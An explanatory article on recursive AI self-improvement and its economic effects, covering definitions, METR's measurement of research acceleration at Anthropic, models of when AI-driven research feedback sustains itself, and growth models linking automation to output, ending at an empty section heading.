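# Recursive AI self-improvement and the economy: growth, adoption and jobs

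## What recursive self-improvement is, and how it could reach the economy

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of artificial intelligence to develop better artificial intelligence, which can then do more of the work on its own successors. It was a thought experiment for decades, but a weak form of it is now ordinary practice at the leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude model wrote more than 80% of the code that its engineers merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If this loop strengthens, the economic effects will depend on whether AI progress keeps accelerating or the speed-up fades, whether businesses keep pace with it, and whether a more productive economy spends and employs more or less.

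### Good's argument and its missing step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to quotations collected by organism.earth.

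The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine may well design a better one, but that doesn't settle how much better it will be, or how much harder the next round will be. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before, so the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. The total gain never passes 20, however many rounds there are. If each round instead adds a little more than the last, the total grows without limit. Good's argument needed an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", which says that a given gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems that it can design.

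In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did much to popularise the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. With *k* below one, the reaction levels off. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Growth was this slow because *k* exceeded one only with the help of a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but it suggests the right questions to ask about RSI, which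 are how much each round of improvement returns and how long a round takes. An AI system that improves its own software can begin the next round far sooner than one that must wait for new chip factories.

He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, had modelled an economy in which computers do skilled human work and world output doubles within months, even though no machine is smarter than a person.

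### Three uses of one term

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three senses. In a note for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, its researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted these uses. For some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any feedback from AI to AI development is enough. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term this way in May, for AI that was "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Others want feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* comes close to this, defining the term as a system improving itself, using the improved version to make further improvements, and so compounding its gains. The strictest use requires full automation. In Anthropic's essay, Marina Favaro and Jack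 Clark mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they add that nobody has achieved this yet.

Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies compounds. Both appear in a newsletter quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a catalogue of definitions from Good to the present.

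A company can have begun recursive self-improvement (RSI) under one definition but not under another. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. By the loosest definition, a self-improvement loop already exists, but by the strictest it does not, because Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. Whether the loop could drive its own acceleration remains unknown. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) as the cause, but the company was still adding compute, and nobody has seen what would happen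 if it stopped.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the strong case, in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This is the better term for the strong case, and it leaves RSI for the broad one. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last even when machines do all the research. Full automation is not necessary either, since progress could accelerate while a fixed number of people kept directing the work. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and, from a rough calculation, judge that the feedback is currently too weak to meet it but is growing stronger. They reserve "intelligence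 explosion" for the mathematical extreme, in which capability reaches infinity in finite time.

### Five links from research to jobs

None of this is yet economics. Between a faster AI laboratory and somebody's wage lies a chain of five links:

1. Better AI speeds up AI research.
2. Firms put the better AI to use.
3. Its use raises productivity.
4. Higher productivity changes prices, wages and profits.
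5. Those changes raise or lower total spending and employment.

Each can break while the one before it holds.

Economists measure how strongly AI capability speeds up research with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another brings about. If AI capability rises by 10% and research goes 5% faster as a result, the elasticity is 0.5. AI can improve a great deal without research speeding up much if some necessary step stays slow. Suppose a change to a program takes nine hours to write and one hour for a colleague to review. AI that writes the code instantly still leaves the hour of review, so the work goes at most ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raised a related objection, that the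 recent gains are largest on tasks a computer can grade, such as code and mathematics. He pointed to a test in which AI agents handled the engineering but failed at open-ended research, where they had to notice that an approach was not working and start again.

How much a slow step limits overall output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one input with another when relative prices change. Suppose AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human labour. If firms respond by using 5% more AI per hour of human work, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is below one, people cannot easily replace the more expensive input, so it takes a growing share of the budget. In the code example, review would become most of the cost.

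Research can also speed up without the gains reaching other firms. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration that METR measured, so no outside customer could have adopted them. Releasing a model may not be enough either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter across the economy. A company could rapidly improve its models' narrow capabilities and still have little new to sell to a hospital or a building firm.

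The next step is from use to productivity, which is output per hour of work. An office that turns out 100 reports in 100 hours, and later 110 in the same time, has raised its productivity by 10%. Using AI does not guarantee such a gain, because employees may spend the time saved on checking the machine's work, or the firm may be unable to use the extra output. Anthropic says that its staff, working with capable models, now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Those responses cover firms that barely used AI as well as firms that used it and gained nothing, so they do not show how much of the problem was low use and how much was use that failed to raise productivity.

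A firm that produces more per hour can pass the gain to customers through lower prices, pass it to workers through higher wages, or keep it as profit. The labour share is the percentage of national income that goes to workers, and it can fall even when their pay does not. If income rises from 100 to 110 dollars while workers' pay stays at 60, the share drops from 60% to about 55%. The effect of cheaper AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, because it pushes the labour share down where firms can easily replace people with AI and can push it up where they cannot.

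Some gains from AI don't show up in prices, wages or profits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a time. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn.

The last step depends on who gets the income and how much of it they spend. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Suppose a firm uses AI to save 100 dollars in wages and keeps the money as profit. If the workers would have spent 90 of it and the owners spend only 40, consumption drops by 50. But consumption is only one part of aggregate demand, the total spending in an economy, which also includes investment, government purchases and exports minus imports. An economy might have 70 of consumption, 15 of investment, 18 of government purchases and net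 exports of minus 3, for a total of 100. If income shifts from wages to profits and consumption falls by 5, but companies invest 5 more in data centres, aggregate demand is still 100. A public dispute in February 2026 between Citrini Research, which publishes investment analysis, and the trading firm Citadel Securities centred on whether investment, lower prices or government would fill such a gap.

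Employment can rise or fall even where spending holds up. Suppose a product needs 10% less labour than before, and the firm cuts its price by 10%. If customers buy 20% more, the firm needs about 8% more labour. If they buy only 5% more, it needs about 5% less. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is about 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The chain also feeds back into AI development, because revenue from customers buys more chips and data, which help to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can run through the revenue of a single AI company, well before AI has a visible effect on national output. For now, though, investors finance much of the laboratories' spending in expectation of future returns. If adoption failed to raise productivity and investors lost patience, research could slow too.

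### Evidence about a loop that has only begun

The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic began in October 2025, so any evidence about its effect on the economy is bound to be thin. No single kind of evidence covers all five links.

An economist can use a formal model to work out how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate, and which assumption the answer depends on most. Estimating the actual strength takes evidence from outside the model, which is often missing. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how much research effort a more capable AI adds, which is one of the three quantities in their condition.

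Scenario writers instead pick the numbers and work out what would follow. This is useful because it forces them to explain how profits at one firm become unemployment in the next town, but it does not make the story likely. If each of the five links in the chain had an 80% chance of holding once the one before it held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three.

Experiments that randomly assign who works with AI give the best evidence of its effects. But they mostly cover particular tasks over weeks or months, and newer models are out by the time the results are published. Making workers faster also doesn't make their company faster by the same amount. METR's researchers made this point about informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, and they treated the polls as very weak evidence.

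Company records are the most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic says that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR had much better access than the public, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a roadmap. That may be true, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

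Official statistics and large business surveys come from outside AI companies and cover the whole economy, but they are slow and average a few heavy users together with everybody else. They may clearly show a fall in hiring without showing whether interest rates, earlier over-hiring or AI caused it. If the figures do not change, that is evidence that AI has not yet had large effects, but much weaker evidence that it will not.

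Forecasts and market prices reflect people's beliefs. They are useful because forecasters and traders may know things that no dataset yet contains, and because beliefs move investment whether or not they are right. But no one has a track record of predicting an event without precedent, and the date Good predicted for his machine passed long ago. In August 2025, METR asked two groups how likely it was that AI progress, by one measure, would speed up threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

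## Models of the research loop: when AI that improves AI speeds up

Good's argument lacked any measure of how much each round of improvement returns. For ordinary research, Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that provides such a measure and explains how research raises an economy's productivity. Cunningham and colleagues add AI to that equation one piece at a time. In the resulting model, whether acceleration sustains itself depends on whether a single number is above or below 1. That number ranges from about 0.1 to about 1.2, depending on which published estimates go into it.

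### One feedback: past ideas and new ones

In this model, algorithmic efficiency grows, meaning that training an AI model to a given level takes less computing power. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so by this measure efficiency rose 700-fold.

Jones's equation, applied to AI, is

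Ȧ = *L*^λ × *A*^φ

where *A* is the level of efficiency, Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the amount by which it improves in a year, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) governs what extra researchers contribute. At λ = 1, twice the staff make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times the progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) is the feedback. It is an elasticity: where efficiency is already 1% higher, new improvements come φ% faster. Old discoveries can give researchers better tools, which pushes φ up, or use up the easy ideas, which pushes it down.

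Progress accelerates by itself only if φ is above one. If φ is between zero and one, past discoveries speed up research, but the growth rate still falls because it is a percentage of a rising level. Suppose φ is 0.5 and efficiency doubles. Researchers now make improvements 1.4 times as fast, but they would have to make them twice as fast to keep the same growth rate, so the growth rate falls by about 30%.

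In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found φ to be well below one, which is why steady growth there has taken more and more researchers. Studies of software and of AI algorithms find the same for this feedback taken alone. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas recently estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion. If people did all the research, these findings would nearly rule out AI progress speeding up on its own.

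### A second feedback, through AI

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI do some of the research. Better algorithms, together with the computing power used for training, produce more capable models, which help to find the next algorithms. The strength of this second loop is the product of its two links. Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and that 1% more capability makes improvements come 0.3% faster. Then 1% more efficiency makes improvements come 0.6% faster through AI. If the old feedback φ adds another 0.5%, the total is 1.1% and growth accelerates, although either loop would fade on its own.

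In the same way, the general rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products, and compare the sum with one. Cunningham and colleagues call this sum the total elasticity. The growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power of the total elasticity minus one. The table applies this rule to a case in which efficiency initially triples every year and the supply of people and computing power stays constant.

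| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in efficiency | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the next tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the original rate | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times the original rate | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

At a total elasticity of 1.2, each tenfold rise in efficiency takes 0.63 times as long as the one before it. Efficiency would therefore become infinite in about 4.6 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. That is impossible, so no real research process could keep a total elasticity of 1.2 for good. At 0.8, progress "fizzles out" only gradually, and efficiency still rises a hundredfold in about seven years, even with no new researchers or chips. A company that keeps adding both can make fast, steady progress for years with a total elasticity below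 one.

### What can weaken the loop

The elasticities can change. The weakest link in the loop is the one from AI capability to new algorithms, because research also needs inputs other than AI.

The computing power available for experiments could also limit the speedup. In 2024 only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs. About 90% went into experiments, broadly defined as training that fed no public product directly. If a laboratory suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips to test their ideas, the increase in its research output would depend almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the standard formula economists use for this, with researchers and experiments given equal weight, an elasticity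 of 2 means that a hundred times the researchers yields about 30 times the research. With an elasticity of 1, it yields ten times. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output never doubles, however many AI researchers the laboratory adds.

This parameter alone could decide the question, but nobody knows its value. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to infer it from how laboratories' choices had responded to changes in the relative price of staff and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. A laboratory could find out by assigning staff and chips to its teams at random, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

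AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how valuable the company finds the models, but running them now takes chips that could be used for the experiments they are supposed to design.

The loop also depends on λ, which measures how much extra AI researchers add even if chips are plentiful. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, use an illustrative model in which twice the researchers produce twice the papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that the rate of software improvement rises 2.6-fold with every doubling of effective research labour. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that experiments with large teams of AI agents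 point to much weaker gains. He grants that more agents solve many problems faster, but finds that on harder problems the gains look logarithmic or worse. If discoveries grow with the logarithm of the number of agents, going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 adds 10%, and going from one billion to two billion adds about 3%. The loop needs a steady return, so it could not sustain itself with an elasticity that shrinks like this.

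The obvious counterexample is OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that around 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, takes such results as a sign that adding agents may become a new way to turn computing power into performance, at least up to a point. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, so experiments with earlier, less coordinated teams may understate what later ones can do. But the Navier–Stokes run does not show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed, which is the point in dispute. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like.

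The link from algorithms to capability can also weaken. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training had been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Many of the best new methods help only with a great deal of computing power. In the extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues sketch, better algorithms help only until they have caught up with the available compute, so part of a large improvement would have no effect until more chips arrived.

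They also give a reason to doubt that this limit is fundamental. Laboratories have had more and more chips, so their researchers have had little incentive to look for methods that work well with few. If chips became the scarce input, researchers might find such methods.

Data could be the limit instead. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, from better filtering of web text to the costly exercises on which companies train finished models. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, but AI systems could help produce the exercises, so the data limit might ease as the feedback loop strengthens. Anson Ho and colleagues, by contrast, argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model get more out of the same data.

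### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI won't help equally with every part of building a model, so a temporary burst of progress is quite likely. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that each take 50 hours. If AI agents make one stage ten times as efficient, the run falls from 100 hours to 55, which nearly doubles overall efficiency. If they then make the same stage ten times as efficient again, the run falls to 50.5 hours, a gain of only 9%. The acceleration is then over unless the agents learn to improve the other stage.

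Some parts can also improve only so far. If the low-level code that runs a model's mathematics already uses half of a chip's theoretical power, further improvements can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where a machine can check results cheaply, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures, where a proposal may need an expensive test. From outside, the early months of a temporary speedup would look the same as those of a self-sustaining acceleration. The recent doubling of pace that METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with either.

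The loop may instead sustain itself only for narrow capabilities. In this version of the model, broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms but contribute nothing to finding them. Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, so that efficiency grows 1.6 times as fast after a tenfold rise. If each further gain in efficiency comes to do half as much for broad capabilities over the same stretch, they grow at only 0.8 times their earlier rate, even though research has accelerated.

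How likely this is depends on how far skill in one field carries over to others. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, whose growth model with computer workers came up earlier, notes that people who learn mathematics best tend to be good at learning other hard things. But he argues that a country that trained everyone mainly in mathematics and sold the world mathematical advice would not get rich, because there is too little demand for the advice and too little of the skill carries over to other jobs. He sees the recent gains of AI in mathematics and coding the same way, and thinks that even real acceleration there need not change society much soon.

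The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the Noahpinion post, draws the opposite conclusion from the same successes. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which current models excel, because results can be checked and much of the work is connecting ideas from neighbouring areas with great persistence. He adds that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. This is a good argument that the narrow loop could become strong, but it is less relevant to broad skills, except where the research itself improves them. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system chasing benchmark scores might find a method for learning from very few examples, which would help almost everywhere, but they still think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

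### Is the loop strong enough now?

To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues first combine people, AI researchers and experimental computing power into one quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes a product of three terms, which has to exceed one:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

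The return to research, λ / (1 − φ), combines both exponents of Jones's equation, but researchers can estimate it without measuring them separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency in the main stage of training tripled every year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues take effort to have tripled each year as well. The return is therefore about 1, which means that each time algorithms become twice as good, a laboratory needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

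They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a score about 4.5 points higher, an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does.

With a return of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, the missing term has to be at least 1 / 6.5, which means each ECI point must make the laboratory's research about 15% more productive for the next point to arrive as quickly as the last. This is because one more ECI point takes roughly 15% more efficiency, and with a return of 1, finding that gain in the same time takes 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had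 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have no direct evidence on that term, so they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift, the gain in their output from using AI, at about fourfold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56, so the loop would have to be 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

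This result is sensitive to its inputs. Ho has since estimated that efficiency is improving tenfold a year, counting all stages of building a model and not just the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate but do not use it in their calibration. Survey respondents may also exaggerate their gains, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table recalculates Cunningham and colleagues' condition with different values for these inputs, which they do not do in their paper.

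| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point | Loop strength if uplift is twofold (about 4% a point) | Loop strength if uplift is fourfold (about 9% a point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | about 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | about 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only one of the four combinations crosses the line, the one that uses the higher estimate for both quantities. There is good reason to doubt it, because if efficiency is now improving tenfold a year, research effort has probably grown faster than threefold too, partly because laboratories run so many more AI agents. If effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise back to about 11% a point, and even a fourfold uplift would leave the loop at 0.8. Calculating the return to research requires both growth rates for the same period and the same activities, and no laboratory has published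 them.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful in research. If the whole fourfold gain came from the latest eight points, each of those points added more than 17%, which is above the threshold even with efficiency tripling yearly. Cunningham and colleagues say the return per point has very likely been rising, so a result below the threshold now doesn't rule out crossing it soon. In the note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming.

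### Why Naam's answer is lower

Naam concluded on Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining, compared with the 0.56 implied by a fourfold uplift. The difference looks large given that both calculations use the same notion of a self-sustaining loop.

Most of it could come from how staff uplift is converted into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues treat the survey's fourfold figure as if all research had become four times as productive. They are being generous, to show that the loop falls short even then. But by one estimate, salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models, and most of the rest was computing. If the shares of spending stay fixed, a fourfold gain on a third of the inputs multiplies total research effort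 by about 1.6. The loop strength then drops to 0.19, a fivefold shortfall. With a twofold uplift it is 0.09, a ten- to elevenfold shortfall.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way of measuring the term, which leads to the same conclusion, though they don't give a final number for it. It uses budgets instead of surveys. If a laboratory spends its money sensibly, the share that goes on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. A 2023 study of the trade-off between a better model and more computing at the point of use implies that a one-point rise in ECI is equivalent to having about 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If running them takes 10% of the research budget, a point adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak.

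These reconstructions match Naam's range, though he may have calculated it differently. They suggest that he and Cunningham's group disagree more about what share of research AI now performs than about how the loop works. The budget version also gives a crude estimate of what the loop would need to sustain itself. At the top of the range for the value of a point, AI researchers would need to account for about half of all research spending. At the bottom, they would need slightly more than all of it, which is impossible, so some other term would have to change. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the share can rise quickly, but the increase started from a low base, and no company has disclosed its current share.

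The budget method treats a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. If a better model can have ideas that no number of weaker models would ever have, the method undervalues it, perhaps greatly. Naam thinks that in teams of AI agents, numbers are a poor substitute for insight on hard problems. If he is right, each gain in the quality of AI researchers should be worth more than the old trade-off implies.

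Naam also estimates low because he thinks benchmark scores overstate how good AI is at actual research. The models in OpenAI's internal data could finish research tasks without human help 80% of the time only when the tasks take a person about 15 minutes. He would have expected about four hours, based on the ECI score of one of OpenAI's 2026 models and a rule of thumb for converting it to task length. He concedes that the tasks are not comparable. Still, if a higher ECI score mostly reflects skills that research doesn't need, each extra point will add little research effort. He also points out that OpenAI's use of AI text per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

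### How long each round takes

In all of these calculations, a better algorithm immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company must first train a new model, test it and give it to its researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a model around that delay. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections or the *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor. This number compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder, counting only the part of the boost that remains after review, testing and the rest of the pipeline.

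The threshold is a reproduction number of one, as in Cunningham's model, but above it the delay limits how fast gains can grow. A gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast the research in between. With a reproduction number of 1.5, an initial advantage can grow to at most 2.25 times its size in a year if the cycle takes six months, and to about 3.4 times if it takes four. More money or chips would bring growth closer to this limit but could not push it past. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number could raise the limit.

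This changes what the case with a total elasticity of 1.2 means, where an endless series of tenfold gains fits into 4.6 years. If each new model takes three months to arrive, that period has room for about 18 rounds, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a Forethought paper, makes the general point that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. It also describes growth paths that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. The economic effects of such a path could be nearly as disruptive as those of an explosion.

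Burtsev's model also separates speed from feedback. In its simplest form, a laboratory that doubles its staff and chips moves faster without changing its reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that the loop has crossed the threshold, and a loop that has only just crossed it may look like ordinary progress for some time. As researchers approach the limits of one set of ideas, research gets harder, and the reproduction number can drop below one again. A new scientific idea could then restart the process.

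His last extension accounts for multiple companies. Laboratories hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and often use the same tools, so an improvement at one raises productivity at others. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each gain at one leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at its rival. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it were alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the gains grow. Tests within one company, like METR's at Anthropic, could therefore find a loop too weak to sustain itself even when the reproduction number for the whole industry is already above 1.

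## Growth models: from better AI to higher output

Faster AI research makes people richer only if better AI helps the rest of the economy produce more. Economists study that step with growth models, small sets of equations that link output to labour, technology and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added AI to such models, and much of the later work builds on theirs. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Depending on the assumptions, output in their models grows at a steady rate, accelerates, or reaches infinity in finite time.

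The effect on growth depends heavily on whether machines take over production, research or both. Trammell and Korinek review these cases separately in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025). They conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

### Machines that do the work

At present, production needs both machines and workers. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than one, so a company that keeps buying machines for the same staff gains less from each additional machine. Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2% a year because technology has made workers more productive.

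If machines can do every job, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, because machines can build more machines. The growth rate is then the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the ratio of a machine's yearly output to its price, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. If people invest 20% of output, 10% of machines wear out each year and each machine produces goods worth its price in a year, the economy grows by 10% a year. If each machine produces goods worth twice its price, growth is 30%. This growth requires no new inventions. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate rises. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

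The usual objection is that natural resources would run short. Growth does eventually stop if production needs a resource that is in fixed supply and that nothing can adequately replace. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. They prefer a weaker version of the objection, in which resources slow growth but never stop it. Today the inputs that people cannot build more of, chiefly labour, earn about two thirds of income, and 1% of technological progress a year yields 1.5% growth. With full automation, the only such inputs left are land and resources, which earn 5% of income, and the same progress yields 20% growth.

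All this holds for machines that can do all the work, and Trammell and Korinek don't estimate when those might arrive. They argue that their arrival doesn't require a sudden leap in AI, because as long as someone could build such machines at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. The next questions are when that might be and what happens during the possibly long period in which machines can do only some tasks.

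### Machines that do the research

Jones's research equation applies to the whole economy as well as to AI algorithms, but the return to research is much lower for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a return of about 1 for algorithms, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated about one third for the economy. At one third, each time productivity doubles, research effort must rise eightfold to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

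If machines replace researchers but people remain essential for making everything else, doubling productivity doubles output, and society can build twice as many machines for its laboratories. Keeping productivity growing at the same rate would take eight times as many, so growth slows. With the population growing by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

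The temporary effect could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Before the effect faded, the extra research might produce machines that can do the rest of the work too.

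The estimate of one third may also be too low when machines do the research. As more people went into research, the average researcher probably became less able, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Correcting for this decline in ability raises the estimated return to about three fifths. The return may be as high as 5 in semiconductors, which means that about 15% more research effort doubles the efficiency of chips, although this estimate ignores what the chip industry borrowed from advances elsewhere. Estimates for software are above 1.

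Other features of research could keep growth bounded. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which limits the speed of research however many researchers there are. AI systems may also need data that only real economic activity generates, so even a million brilliant AI researchers might have to wait for it. Research also has to be profitable. A company pays for research because it expects to earn money until a rival does better, and if rivals do better within weeks, the research never pays for itself. In one of the models by Aghion and his co-authors, automating part of research lowers growth for this reason.

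Economists have argued for decades over which of these descriptions fits the data. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post by a contributor to this literature, raises the concern that writers on AI rely too heavily on the version in which ideas get harder to find and growth depends on ever more researchers. One reason it gives is that Charles Jones, the main proponent of that version, also happens to be interested in AI. The conditions for explosive growth described below assume that version.

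### When output pays for more research

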